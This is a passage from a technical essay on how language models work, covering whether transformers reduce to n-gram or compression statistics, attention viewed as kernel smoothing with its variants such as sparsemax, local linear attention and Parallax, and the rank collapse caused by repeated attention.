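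Shalizi doesn't claim to know what this means in practice. A table needs a separate rule for each long context, but a network can apply the same computation to all of them. A model can also use its own output as memory. *How Transformers Learn Regular Language Recognition* (2025) describes a one-layer transformer trained only to judge whether a string begins and ends with the same symbol. Without further training, it can tell whether a string contains an even or odd number of b's if its answers are fed back in as text, because they carry the one bit of information it needs from step to step. The argument may not apply at all to hybrid models such as Qwen3.5, whose running summaries have no fixed cut-off.

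### Could a compression program do as well?

Shalizi would like to give Lempel-Ziv, the family of compression algorithms behind gzip, the same resources as the neural network to find out what the network contributes. One version, LZ78, reads a text from left to right and builds a dictionary. At each step it adds the shortest next string not yet in the dictionary, so each new entry is either a single symbol or an old entry plus one symbol. For example, it splits 01100110011 into 0, 1, 10, 01, 100 and 11.

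Any compressor is also a predictor. If it stores a text $x$ in $\ell(x)$ bits, it implicitly gives that text the probability $2^{-\ell(x)}$, and gives a next symbol $a$ the probability

$$P(a\mid x)=2^{-(\ell(xa)-\ell(x))}$$

A symbol that adds one bit to the compressed text has probability 1/2, and one that adds ten bits has probability about 1/1000. For a very wide class of random sources, Lempel-Ziv's bits per symbol approach the theoretical minimum as the text grows, so with unlimited text no other predictor would do better on average.

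In his notebook, Shalizi proposes building a Lempel-Ziv program with as much memory as a large language model uses for its parameters, training it on the same text, and putting it inside a chatbot. He predicts a similar perplexity, but adds that even the web may not contain enough text for the theoretical guarantee to take effect. A rough calculation suggests that the web is too small. If the text has $n$ characters and $h$ bits of information per character, the number of dictionary entries $C$ roughly satisfies $C\log_2C=nh$. With ten trillion characters and one bit per character, a common estimate for English, the average entry is 38 characters long, so the program would still be predicting from a few words of context.

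Nobody seems to have run the full experiment. The closest study Shalizi has found is *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang and colleagues, 2023), which used ordinary gzip, with its small memory. When gzip and the language model Chinchilla 70B each completed rows of pixels in images, gzip's completions were much noisier. The test put gzip at a disadvantage by having it generate one byte at a time, because its dictionary entries can span several bytes.

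*A Family of LZ78-based Universal Sequential Probability Assignments* (2024) comes closer to the proposed algorithm, but on a small scale. The researchers trained an LZ78 generator for six minutes on 500 megabytes of TinyStories, simple children's stories written by GPT-4. The output has the tone of a children's story and many plausible phrases, but they don't fit together, as in "Anna and Ben felt sorry for the stars". The researchers thought neural networks would generally do better with the same data but worse with the same limited computing power, and left the direct comparison for later.

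### Describing a transformer with n-gram rules

Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, tested how far counts can describe a real transformer, using more flexible rules than an ordinary n-gram model has. Each rule looks at up to seven of the latest tokens and does one of three things with each. It keeps the token, drops it, or ignores what it is by replacing it with a wildcard. For the context "the tired dog", keeping everything means counting what followed those three words in the training text. Dropping "tired" means counting what followed "the dog". Putting a wildcard there means counting what followed "the", any token at all, and then "dog". If $\alpha$ is the resulting pattern, the rule gives token $t$ the probability

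$$R(t)=\frac{\#(\alpha\,t)}{\#(\alpha\,*)}$$

where $*$ stands for any token. Seven tokens of context yield several hundred distinct rules.

Nguyen trained a transformer with 160 million parameters on TinyStories. For each of about 22,000 tokens in 100 stories outside the training set, he picked the rule whose probabilities were closest to the transformer's. That rule's top token matched the transformer's 79% of the time. For a model with 1.4 billion parameters trained on Wikipedia, the top tokens matched 68% of the time.

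In one of the stories, "Roxy loved to" is followed by "climb", but the transformer's top prediction was "play". The closest rule, which matches a full stop, any token in place of "Roxy", and then "loved to", also predicted "play". The name apparently made little difference to the transformer's prediction.

Much of the agreement depends on being able to choose among rules:

| Rules available, with up to seven tokens of context | TinyStories | Wikipedia |
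|---|---|---|
| One fixed procedure: use the longest recent sequence that occurs in the training text | 56.7% | 43.9% |
| Best rule that keeps an unbroken run of recent tokens | 65.2% | 52.7% |
| Best rule that keeps or drops each token | 71.2% | 59.0% |
| Best rule that keeps, drops or ignores each token | 78.9% | 67.7% |

Only the first row is a prediction of what the transformer will do. For the other rows, Nguyen chose the rule after seeing the transformer's answer. To use the rules in place of the transformer, we would need to know in advance whether "tired" matters in this context, and the counts don't determine that. Engram's n-gram tables need their gate for a similar reason. Nguyen says explicitly that the rules describe the transformer's predictions but don't explain them.

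Agreement on the top token can mean little on its own. If there were one rule for each token in the vocabulary, and each rule always predicted its own token, some rule would match the transformer's top token every time. To guard against this, Nguyen also measured how far apart the full sets of probabilities were. On TinyStories, turning the best rule's prediction into the transformer's would require moving 27% of the probability between tokens, compared with 47% for the fixed procedure. So the rules capture something about the transformer's predictions beyond the top token, though a sizeable gap remains.

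Nguyen found other evidence that n-gram statistics matter. When the same transformer was trained five times on differently shuffled data, the predictions that all five versions agreed on also tended to be close to some rule's, even for rare contexts. But the rules didn't account for improvement with size. Among models trained for one pass through TinyStories, going from 160 million to 1.4 billion parameters raised the share of correct next tokens from 63.2% to 66.9%, while agreement with the best rule hardly changed, going from 79.6% to 79.3%. The larger model may have been better at selecting what to use from the context, or better on tokens that no rule matched.

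### Larger models and longer contexts

Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, tried to predict the log-probability that language models gave to each word in new sentences. They used the word's frequency, its 5-gram probability, and how similar its meaning is to that of the surrounding words. They tested this on over 1,400 training snapshots of models with up to 12 billion parameters, mostly transformers but also two other designs, Mamba and RWKV.

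The abstract reports that these three quantities explain up to 98% of the variance. That peak comes early in training, when models have learned little more than which words are common. The share then fell, most sharply in the largest models of Pythia, a family of open transformers, though it never dropped below half. By then the large models were starting to beat the small ones on standard benchmarks, which suggests they had begun to use information that the three quantities don't capture. The large models' predictions also moved further from the frequencies of single words and short sequences. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (2026) found a similar trend. The rank correlation between Pythia's predictions and 5-gram scores from Wikipedia was 0.57 for the model with 70 million parameters and 0.44 for the one with 2.8 billion.

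Correlations like these are weak evidence for the strong claim, because 5-gram counts predict English fairly well, so even a perfect predictor would correlate with them. Michaelov and colleagues found a bias that is better evidence. Even late in training, models gave common words more probability than the 5-gram counts justified. We would expect this kind of error if simple frequencies still had some influence.

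A more direct test is whether counting predicts text as well as a transformer when both have the same context. *What's in a Tree?* (Das, Cagnetta and colleagues, 2026) compared a wide range of predictors on TinyStories with up to 32 tokens of context. Several kinds of language model reached practically the same loss at each context length, which Das and colleagues take to be close to the best possible. Counting methods did much worse, including one that searches the training text for the longest match. If transformers merely reproduced counts, their loss would have been roughly the same as that of the counting methods. The researchers also tested their own model, which learns to merge neighbouring tokens' vectors step by step in a tree. It matched the language models up to about eight tokens of context, but deep transformers were better beyond that.

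None of these comparisons includes one of today's strongest models. Nguyen thought it intuitively clear that the best models of 2024 already went well beyond n-gram rules, because writing something like a thirty-line rhyming poem about mathematics takes a grasp of concepts that matching individual tokens can't supply. He also speculated that richer rules, based on statistics about categories of words instead of individual tokens, might still describe such models. Such rules would go beyond the strong claim, because they could apply to sequences that never occurred in the training text.

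### Equal loss, different behaviour

Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position: Understanding LLMs Requires More Than Statistical Generalization*, argue that even a perfect fit to the text distribution would leave open what a model has learned. If $p$ is the true distribution of texts and $q$ is the model's, then the test loss exceeds its minimum by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

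A text that never occurs has $p(x)=0$ and adds nothing to the sum. The model still gives some answer if a user types the beginning of such a text, but the loss does not constrain that answer. Statisticians call a property non-identifiable if even unlimited data cannot determine it.

To show this, Reizinger and colleagues trained transformers on strings such as ab, aabb and aaabbb, which have equally many a's and b's and never have an a after a b. They then gave the transformers prompts that broke the second rule, such as abaa, and checked whether the completed strings had equally many a's and b's. An ordinarily trained transformer balanced the letters in 43.7% of cases, averaged over 20 training runs, while an untrained one never did. They gave two other models additional training, one on examples that help with this balancing and the other on examples meant to spoil it. All three trained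 models reached the same minimal test loss, but their success on the unusual prompts differed widely.

In real text, almost any sequence of words has some chance of occurring, but the problem is nearly as bad for rare prompts. Suppose one context in a billion is a certain kind of puzzle, and a model gives the correct next token in those contexts a probability $e^{10}$ (about 22,000) times lower than it should. Its average loss rises by only $10^{-8}$, far too little to notice. Reizinger and colleagues proved a result of this kind about in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. In a simplified setting, for any model with this ability, there is another without it whose loss is arbitrarily close to the first model's.

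This weakens both sides' arguments if they rest on the loss alone. A low loss doesn't show that a model has learned the rules behind its text, and the statistics of the text don't determine how the model will respond to prompts that are rare or absent there. Those responses depend on what Reizinger and colleagues call inductive biases, the tendencies of the architecture and training method to favour some solutions over others that fit equally well. Identifying these biases requires experiments outside the training distribution, such as controlled tests with unseen rules, and an account of which computations a transformer's layers make easy.

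## Is attention a kernel smoother?

Attention has the form of a kernel smoother, which predicts a value at a point by averaging known values, each weighted by its similarity to that point. Researchers can therefore draw on sixty years of statistics about when such averages go wrong and how to correct them, and they have begun to try the corrections on transformers. The shared form alone can't explain why a trained model works.

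### From nearest neighbours to attention

Suppose we know a function's values $y_1,\dots,y_n$ at points $x_1,\dots,x_n$ and want to estimate its value at a new point $x$. The simplest method copies the value of the nearest known point. Averaging the $k$ nearest is less sensitive to noise, but it counts the furthest of them as much as the closest. In 1964 Elizbar Nadaraya and Geoffrey Watson independently proposed averaging all the known values, with weights from a kernel $K$, a function that measures similarity and is never negative:

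$$\hat y(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{K(x,x_i)}{\sum_{j}K(x,x_j)}\,y_i$$

The same weighted average is the constant $c$ that minimises $\sum_i K(x,x_i)(y_i-c)^2$, as we can see by setting the derivative to zero. Statisticians therefore call the method a local constant fit.

To get attention, let the new point be a query, the known points the keys and the known values the value vectors, and choose $K(q,k)=\exp(q\cdot k/\sqrt d)$. Dividing each weight by their sum is what the softmax does. The known points here are tokens of the current text. (Whether a whole trained model averages over its training examples is a separate question.)

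Tsai, Bai and colleagues described attention as a kernel smoother in *Transformer Dissection* (2019), two years after the transformer appeared. Shalizi worked this out independently in 2023, after reading Vaswani and colleagues carefully several times and still not understanding what attention was for. He later credited Tsai and colleagues with what seems to be the first published statement of the idea.

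The most familiar kernel is the Gaussian, $\exp(-\|q-k\|^2/2h^2)$, which depends only on distance. The bandwidth $h$ decides how quickly the weights fall as distance grows. Attention uses a dot product instead, but the two are closely related, because $\|q-k\|^2=\|q\|^2+\|k\|^2-2\,q\cdot k$. Rearranging gives

$$\exp\!\Big(\frac{q\cdot k}{\sqrt d}\Big)=\exp\!\Big(\frac{\|q\|^2}{2\sqrt d}\Big)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{\|k\|^2}{2\sqrt d}\Big)\,\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\|q-k\|^2}{2\sqrt d}\Big)$$

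The factor with $\|q\|$ is the same for every key, so it cancels when the weights are divided by their sum. The last factor is a Gaussian kernel with $h^2=\sqrt d$. If all keys have the same length, the factor with $\|k\|$ cancels too, and attention is exactly Gaussian smoothing. Otherwise, it is Gaussian smoothing with extra weight for long keys, which *DiScoFormer* (Ilin, Sushko and Krishna, 2026) proves in a more general form.

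For example, without the $\sqrt d$, the query (2, 0) and the unit-length keys (1, 0), (0.5, 0.87) and (0, 1) have scores of 2, 1 and 0 and squared distances of 1, 3 and 5. Softmax and Gaussian smoothing both give the keys weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Tripling the second key's length makes it the furthest from the query, so Gaussian smoothing cuts its weight to 0.04. But its score rises to 3, so attention gives it a weight of 0.71.

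This difference could matter a great deal, but it apparently doesn't. Tsai and colleagues trained language models on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, with several kernels for comparing the tokens' content. Their perplexities were as follows:

| Kernel | Separate query and key matrices | One shared matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential of the dot product (standard) | 24.10 | 24.01 |
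| Gaussian | 24.13 | 24.21 |
| Square of the dot product | 25.91 | 26.25 |
| Dot product itself | did not converge | did not converge |

The standard kernel and the Gaussian perform almost equally well. The plain dot product probably failed because it can be negative, and with negative weights the result is no longer an average. Tsai and colleagues attribute the squared version's weaker result to its finite number of features. A simpler possibility is that squaring removes the sign, so a key pointing directly away from the query gets as much weight as one pointing directly towards it.

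### One setting, from lookup to average

Suppose the three keys of length 1 have the values 10, 20 and 60. Multiplying all the scores by the same number changes the output as follows.

| Scores multiplied by | Weights | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.99995, 0.00005, almost 0 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 16.9 |
| 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 30.0 |

Multiplying the scores by 10 has the same effect as dividing $h^2$ by 10. With a narrow bandwidth, attention returns the best match's value almost unchanged. As the bandwidth grows without limit, the output approaches the plain average of all the values. The choice of bandwidth is therefore a compromise between passing on the noise in individual values and blurring real differences between them.

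*Sparse Attention as Compact Kernel Regression* (Santos, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) points out that the standard division by $\sqrt d$ amounts to a bandwidth of $d^{1/4}$, or about 3.4 for the 128-entry keys of Llama 3.1 8B. Training can change the effective bandwidth, for example by doubling the query matrix, which doubles every score. The bandwidth can also differ from token to token. If keys have equal length, a query's direction determines how they rank, and its length determines how sharply the weights fall from the best match to the rest.

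The words "query", "key" and "value" come from the lookup end of this range. They suit a head that picks out one earlier token and passes on its value, but they are misleading for a head with a wide bandwidth, whose output is a blend that may resemble none of the stored values. Shalizi objects even more strongly to the word "attention", because human attention is selective and depends on the person's current state, whereas softmax gives some weight to every available vector and uses only similarity. Shalizi is right that every vector gets some weight, though that weight can be vanishingly small. The point about current state is less convincing for a deep model, where the query comes from a vector that already carries information about the context.

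The terms of kernel smoothing can describe attention anywhere from looking up one value to averaging them all, which is a good reason to prefer them. But readers may take them to mean that the values are noisy measurements of a function that exists independently of the model, and a transformer layer has no such function.

### Where attention departs from the classical method

Shalizi contrasts two reactions to the identity, "it's just kernel smoothing" and "you can do that with just kernel smoothing!?!" Many able researchers worked on kernel methods for years without getting anything like a modern language model. If attention is a kernel smoother, then much of its success must come from how it differs from the smoothers they used, or from the rest of the network.

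One difference is that attention learns its kernel. Craig and Tibshirani (2025) note in *Supervised learning pays attention* that the Nadaraya–Watson method takes distances between points as given, while attention learns from the outcomes which differences matter. They apply this idea to ordinary regression. Their method first trains a random forest (a large set of decision trees) to predict the outcome, and treats two cases as similar if many of the trees put them in the same group. For each new case, it then fits a linear model that gives similar cases more weight, and blends the result with a single model fitted to all the data. It predicted better than a nearest-neighbour average on 11 of 12 public datasets. The two methods differ in more than their measure of similarity, so the gain can't be attributed to the learned similarity alone. But when Craig and Tibshirani used a simpler learned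 similarity, which only weighted each feature by its importance, their method did much worse.

Attention's kernel can also be asymmetric, whereas a classical kernel gives two points the same similarity in either order. In Craig and Tibshirani's example, "Harvey played with Jonny on the swings before he went home", the word "he" may give most weight to "Harvey" while "Harvey" gives more to "played" than to "he". With separate query and key matrices, a token can even give the most weight to tokens whose vectors are least like its own. Yet this freedom seems to matter little, since sharing one matrix between queries and keys changed perplexity by only 0.1 with the standard kernel in the table above. The part of the kernel that handled positions stayed asymmetric in that test. In a German–English translation model without such a part, sharing the matrix lowered the BLEU score, a measure of overlap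 with human translations, only from 33.98 to 33.78.

The values are also learned, and they come from the same token vectors as the keys. This undermines the classical guarantees, which assume a fixed function and independently drawn points. Shalizi notes that rotating all queries and keys by the same amount leaves every score unchanged, so many different pairs of matrices define the same kernel. Any invertible change to the token vectors can also be cancelled by a matching change to the matrices. These equivalences make individual parameters hard to interpret, but they may help training because many solutions are equally good.

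A layer also runs many smoothers, called heads, side by side and combines their results linearly. Shalizi isn't sure why several work better than one. Ilin and colleagues trained a small transformer to estimate, from a sample of points, how densely the points are packed around any location. Gaussian kernels are a classic tool for this task, and the average weights in the first layer matched one closely, but the individual heads varied more. Of the eight heads, three favoured near or middling distances, one distant points and four particular directions. So even on a task suited to Gaussian smoothing, most of the heads weren't simply averaging nearby points.

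Language has an order, but a kernel smoother gives the same answer however we shuffle its data, so transformers have to build positions into the kernel. Tsai and colleagues found that how they do this matters far more than the choice between the exponential and Gaussian kernels. On WikiText-103, perplexity was 30.97 when they added a position vector to each token's vector, and 24.10 with a kernel that multiplies a similarity of content by a separate factor for relative position. Leaving positions out altogether did no worse than adding them, at 30.92, because the mask still provides some information about order. With the mask, the third token averages over three tokens and the fourth over four. In translation, where part of the model has no mask, removing all position information cut the BLEU score from 34.71 to 14.47.

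### New kernels for positions

If the smoothing account is useful, it should suggest designs that work better than the standard one, and position encoding is an obvious place to start. Most current models, including Llama, use rotary encoding, which rotates queries and keys so that the score depends on the distance between tokens as well as on their content. Rotation leaves lengths unchanged, so the identity with Gaussian smoothing still holds for the rotated vectors.

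Bunks, Dixon and Di Giorgi (2025), in *Composing Kernel Models with Self-Attention*, replaced the rotation with an explicit kernel. Products and sums of valid kernels are also valid, so they multiplied the content kernel by a sum of eight terms, each of which oscillates with distance while its amplitude decays. This added 32 learnable parameters. They trained a four-layer character-level model on the works of Charles Dickens, and it reached a clearly lower validation loss than the same model with rotary encoding. A version with decay but no oscillation had a loss between the two.

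The corpus has only 13 million characters, though, and by a rough count the model was trained on each of them about a thousand times. Some of the advantage could therefore come from less overfitting, which would matter much less for a large model trained on most of its text only once.

*Robust Filter Attention* (Racioppo, 2026) lets the kernel's width vary with the distance between tokens. It treats each earlier token as a noisy observation of a state that has since changed, so a token's uncertainty depends on how long ago it occurred. Rotary encoding is the special case without noise or decay. Within the training context length, the design matched or improved on rotary encoding's perplexity, and on longer contexts it stayed stable while rotary encoding deteriorated sharply.

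### Kernels that reach zero

A Gaussian kernel never reaches zero, and in a long text the small weights add up. If one relevant token has a score of 10 and all the others have a score of 0, it gets 96% of the weight among 1,000 others, but only 18% among 100,000. Statisticians often use compact kernels, which give no weight to points beyond a certain distance $h$. A standard one is the Epanechnikov kernel, $1-\|u\|^2/h^2$, where $u$ is the difference between the two points and negative values are set to zero.

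Santos and colleagues show that machine-learning researchers had already reinvented Epanechnikov smoothing as sparsemax, a replacement for softmax from 2016. Sparsemax subtracts a threshold from every score and sets negative results to zero, with the threshold chosen so that the weights add up to 1. For scores of 1, 0.5 and 0, it gives weights of 0.75, 0.25 and 0, while softmax gives 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. If queries and keys have length 1, sparsemax is exactly Epanechnikov smoothing with a bandwidth that adapts to each query. Squaring or cubing the Epanechnikov kernel gives smoother versions, which also match existing alternatives to softmax.

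They tested these kernels in Memory Mosaics, a relative of the transformer. It uses one vector as both query and key, so its attention is strictly a kernel smoother. On simple children's stories, the compact kernels with adaptive bandwidths had a lower loss than the Gaussian in models with one or eight layers. With 12 layers, nearly all the kernels performed about equally well.

In the second test, models had to infer the rules of an artificial language from sample strings. After training on 40,000 examples, the Gaussian and Epanechnikov (sparsemax) versions both scored 95.4%, and a standard transformer scored 95.5%. A version that used Gaussian weights for only the 16 nearest keys scored 95.0%, but one that gave the 16 nearest keys equal weight scored 86.4%. The weights evidently need to fall with distance, but exactly how they fall makes little difference, much as Tsai and colleagues found.

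Compact kernels did have a clear advantage on sequences longer than those in training. In one recall task, at 32 times the training length, the cubed kernel averaged 61% accuracy, compared with 27% for a Gaussian restricted to the 32 nearest keys. Sorting was much harder to extend to longer sequences, and the best kernel averaged 34% at four times the training length. All the models had fewer than a billion parameters, so it isn't clear that large models would benefit.

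### Fitting a line instead of a constant

A weighted average with positive weights always lies within the range of the values it averages. Suppose the keys are the numbers 1, 2 and 3, with values 10, 20 and 30, and the query is 0. The values lie on a line that equals 0 at the query, but every kernel smoother returns at least 10. Statisticians call this boundary bias, and they usually correct it by fitting a weighted straight line instead of a constant. With equal weights on the three points, the line's prediction at 0 is $\tfrac43\cdot10+\tfrac13\cdot20-\tfrac23\cdot30=0$. This prediction can fall outside the range of the values because the furthest point has a negative coefficient.

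Zuo, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Local Linear Attention*, built this remedy into attention. They expect boundary bias to be common in language models, because keys have many dimensions and the model always predicts the next position. They also found that, for functions that change steeply at the boundary, the squared error of a kernel smoother falls no faster than $n^{-3/(d+3)}$ as the number $n$ of keys grows, while the local linear fit achieves $n^{-4/(d+4)}$ or better.

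Both rates are too slow to be useful for a real head. With $d=128$, halving the error takes about $10^{13}$ times as many keys at the first rate and about $10^{10}$ at the second. Smoothing theory therefore can't explain by itself why attention works with a few thousand tokens. For smoothing to work with so few, the keys would have to vary mainly along a few directions, or the function would have to be much simpler than the theory assumes.

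Zuo and colleagues compared the methods without training on synthetic data in which the linear relation between keys and values changed from one segment of the sequence to the next. Local linear attention kept improving as it saw more data within each segment, while ordinary attention did not. The test favoured local linear attention because the data were piecewise linear and the method fits linear functions. In small trained models, local linear attention was also better at recalling values from the context, but it only matched ordinary attention at tracking which items had swapped places. It needed too much computation and was too numerically sensitive for training large language models.

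Zuo, Pai and colleagues (2026), in *Parallax*, made it cheap enough. They start from an exact rewriting of the local linear prediction as ordinary attention minus a correction. The correction multiplies the covariance between values and keys, measured with the attention weights, by a vector $\rho_i$. In the original method, finding $\rho_i$ means solving a system of equations for every query. Parallax instead computes it from the token's vector $x_i$ with one more learned matrix:

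$$o_i=\sum_{j\le i}a_{ij}v_j-\Sigma^{(i)}_{KV}\,\rho_i,\qquad \rho_i=W_Rx_i$$

In models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, Parallax had lower perplexity than ordinary attention throughout training and did better on downstream benchmarks, even when the two models had the same number of parameters or used the same amount of computation. But the advantage appeared only with Muon, a recent optimiser that gives every direction of a matrix update the same size. With AdamW, long the standard choice, the two designs were about equal.

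This is the largest test of a design taken from smoothing theory, and the design performed better. The result is weaker evidence that boundary bias was the problem. In the exact formula, one factor strengthens the correction when the query lies far from the centre of the keys, where boundary bias occurs. Parallax drops this factor because it makes training unstable once $\rho_i$ is learned. The remaining learned correction no longer fits a line and may help for some other reason.

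Some layers that are not kernel smoothers can still be seen as solving the same regression problem in a different way. With an unlimited bandwidth, the local linear fit becomes a single linear fit to all the keys and values so far. Zuo and colleagues describe Gated DeltaNet, which three quarters of Qwen3.5's layers use, as taking one step of gradient descent towards such a fit with each new token.

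### Freezing the kernel

All these designs change the kernel's form and then train it. Dong and colleagues instead left the kernel untrained. On Wikipedia text and simple retrieval, freezing the query and key matrices at their random starting values hurt performance modestly, while mixing tokens with a fixed random matrix hurt it much more. Their other tasks show which problems need a kernel at all.

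| Task | Standard | Frozen query and key matrices | Fixed random mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Educational web text (log perplexity, lower is better) | 3.05 | 3.16 | 4.08 |
| Repeated retrieval | 99.99% | 96.73% | 48.58% |
| Adding ten-digit numbers | 98.58% | 100% | 100% |
| Checking whether parentheses balance | 95.80% | 97.38% | 96.17% |
| Judging whether a review is positive | 90.55% | 90.86% | 92.56% |

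The ordinary perplexities on web text are about 21, 24 and 59. Repeated retrieval means looking up what followed the previous occurrence of a token, then doing the same with the result. In the sequence "adcada", the "a" before the final one is followed by "d", and the "d" before that one is followed by "c", so two steps give "c".

The frozen matrices did so well partly because training could still change the kernel. A score depends on both the matrices and the token vectors they multiply, and the vectors weren't frozen. They could partly make up for what the matrices couldn't learn, which is an example of Shalizi's point about compensating changes. Dong and colleagues found that a frozen model had formed an induction head, in which one layer marks each token with the token before it, and a later layer uses the mark to find what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. The compensation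 has limits, presumably because the same vectors must suit the random matrices of every head. The frozen model's retrieval accuracy fell sooner than the standard model's as the number of pairs to search grew. In a test of memorising random pairs, the standard model learned all of them and the frozen one learned 69%, although it had only 8% fewer trainable parameters.

Fixed random mixing is not kernel smoothing, but it matched or beat the standard model on the last three tasks in the table, so the smoothing account can't explain a transformer's success on those tasks. Dong and colleagues suggest that a model can judge a review's tone from its words taken together, without looking up any particular word.

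Fixed mixing did much worse on text, and part of the gap may come from how the models handle positions. Rotary encoding needs queries and keys, so the fixed-mixing model had to add position vectors to its token vectors instead. In Tsai and colleagues' experiments on WikiText-103, adding positions this way raised log perplexity by 0.25 compared with using a kernel with a separate position factor. On the same dataset, the fixed-mixing model was 0.66 worse than the frozen one. The models differ too much to subtract one figure from the other, but the handling of positions probably accounts for less than half of the gap.

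## Does repeated smoothing help the model or harm it?

One round of attention can remove noise from the tokens' vectors, but a transformer applies attention many times in succession (32 in Llama 3.1 8B). Each extra round of averaging tends to make the vectors more alike. A language model has to predict a different next word at each position, so some differences between the vectors must remain.

### What an average gains and loses

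Suppose three tokens have true values of 9, 3 and 0, but the model has only noisy versions of them, with independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$. To smooth the first token's value, we average all three with weights 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The noise variance falls to $(0.6^2+0.3^2+0.1^2)\sigma^2=0.46\sigma^2$. But the average is now centred on 6.3 instead of 9, a bias of −2.7. The expected squared error is the squared bias plus the variance, $7.29+0.46\sigma^2$, compared with $\sigma^2$ if we leave the value alone. Averaging therefore helps only if the noise has a standard deviation above about 3.7.

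Accepting some bias to reduce the effect of noise is a form of regularisation. Abdullaev and Nguyen (2025), in *Transformer Meets Twicing*, build on earlier work that derives attention from a method for removing noise from images. In a simplified version, the method starts from noisy vectors $f_i$ and looks for vectors $u_i$ that minimise

$$\tfrac14\sum_{i,j}w_{ij}\|u_i-u_j\|^2+\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i\|u_i-f_i\|^2$$

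The first term penalises differences between similar tokens, and the second keeps the result close to the original. If the weights $w_{ij}$ are fixed and symmetric, setting the derivative to zero gives

$$u_i=\frac{\lambda f_i+\sum_jw_{ij}u_j}{\lambda+\sum_jw_{ij}}$$

With $\lambda=0$, one step of this calculation takes a weighted average, as attention does, but the match is loose because attention's weights are neither fixed nor symmetric. Setting $\lambda$ to zero also removes the only term that opposes smoothing, and the remaining penalty is smallest when all the vectors are identical.

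This is weaker evidence that a model will do well on new text than the word "regularisation" implies. In statistics, regularisation usually stops a model from fitting noise in its training data. Attention averages over the tokens of a single text, which aren't repeated measurements of the same thing.

### How repetition makes tokens alike

To see what repeated averaging does, take the same three values without noise and apply one matrix again and again:

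$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0.6&0.3&0.1\\0.3&0.4&0.3\\0.1&0.3&0.6\end{pmatrix}$$

| Rounds of averaging | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Largest minus smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 3 | 0 | 9 |
| 1 | 6.30 | 3.90 | 1.80 | 4.50 |
| 2 | 5.13 | 3.99 | 2.88 | 2.25 |
| 5 | 4.14 | 4.00 | 3.86 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 4.004 | 4.000 | 3.996 | 0.009 |

The matrix leaves the pattern (1, 1, 1) unchanged, halves (1, 0, −1) and shrinks (1, −2, 1) to a tenth. Patterns that a matrix only rescales are its eigenvectors, and the factors, here 1, 0.5 and 0.1, are its eigenvalues. Repeated averaging preserves only the part that all tokens share. Masking later tokens doesn't prevent this. If each token takes the plain average of itself and its predecessors, the values go from (9, 3, 0) to (9, 6, 4) and then (9, 7.5, 6.3), and all approach 9, the value of the first token.

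Real attention recomputes its weights in every layer, which can make the collapse much faster. Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*, measured the differences between tokens by the distance $r$ from the matrix of token vectors to the nearest matrix with identical rows. They proved that a layer with $H$ heads changes $r$ to at most

$$r'\le\frac{4\beta H}{\sqrt d}\,r^3$$

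where $\beta$ is a bound on the size of the weight matrices. If the factor in front is 1, differences of 0.5 shrink to at most 0.125, then 0.002, then 0.000000007. After $L$ layers the exponent is $3^L$, so the decline is doubly exponential. The cube arises because similar tokens have similar queries and keys. The rows of the attention matrix then differ from one another by an amount proportional to $r^2$, and these rows multiply token differences of size $r$.

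The theorem assumes that the network has no skip connections or feed-forward blocks, that every token can draw on every other, and that the weights are bounded. It guarantees collapse only if the tokens start out fairly similar, because with the same factor of 1, the inequality would allow differences of 2 to grow to 8. Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas found that collapse was more widespread in practice than their bound guarantees. When they removed the skip connections from three trained language models, BERT, ALBERT and XLNet, the tokens rapidly became alike. Keeping the feed-forward blocks didn't help, but those blocks were receiving inputs unlike any in their training, and the researchers expected retraining to slow the collapse.

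Skip connections let a token's vector bypass any layer, so the output is a sum over paths, each of which passes through some attention heads and skips the rest. In small six-layer models, Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas kept only the paths of a given length. Paths through a single head reached accuracies above 80% on memorising random labels and 60% on sorting letters, while long paths did little better than guessing. They concluded that a transformer behaves like a collection of shallow networks. This slightly overstates the shallowness, since the attention weights along a short path can still depend on how earlier layers changed the tokens.

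### Correcting the filter

In signal processing, a low-pass filter removes rapid variation and keeps slow variation. Several research groups describe attention as a low-pass filter and treat the loss of variation as a defect. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Abdullaev and Nguyen found that the average cosine similarity between tokens in DeiT, a transformer that classifies images, rose with depth to just under 0.9.

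Their remedy, Twicing Attention, takes an old correction from kernel smoothing. It smooths the values $V$, smooths the part that the first pass removed, and adds the two results:

$$AV+A(V-AV)=(2A-A^2)V$$

In the three-token example, the first pass gives (6.30, 3.90, 1.80) and removes (2.70, −0.90, −1.80). Twicing smooths the removed part and adds it back, which gives (7.47, 3.81, 0.72), closer to the original (9, 3, 0). An eigenvalue $x$ of the averaging matrix becomes $2x-x^2$, so 0.5 becomes 0.75. Twicing slows the collapse but doesn't stop it. After ten rounds the values still span about 0.5, compared with 0.009 for ordinary averaging. If the eigenvalues are spread evenly between 0 and 1, their average after $n$ rounds falls roughly as $1/n$ for ordinary averaging and as $0.89/\sqrt n$ for twicing.

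| Test | Standard attention | Twicing Attention |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, images classified correctly | 72.00% | 72.60% |
| ImageNet, after one kind of adversarial change to the images | 8.16% | 9.15% |
| WikiText-103, perplexity (lower is better) | 37.51 | 36.69 |
| Computation per image, in billions of operations | 1.25 | 1.33 |

Using the correction only in the last three of DeiT's 12 layers raised accuracy on ordinary images to 72.31%, about half the full improvement, with less than 2% more computation. The improvements are consistent but small. On FAN, a stronger image model, accuracy rose only from 77.09% to 77.18%. The theory leaves out skip connections and feed-forward blocks, so there may be less smoothing to correct than it predicts.

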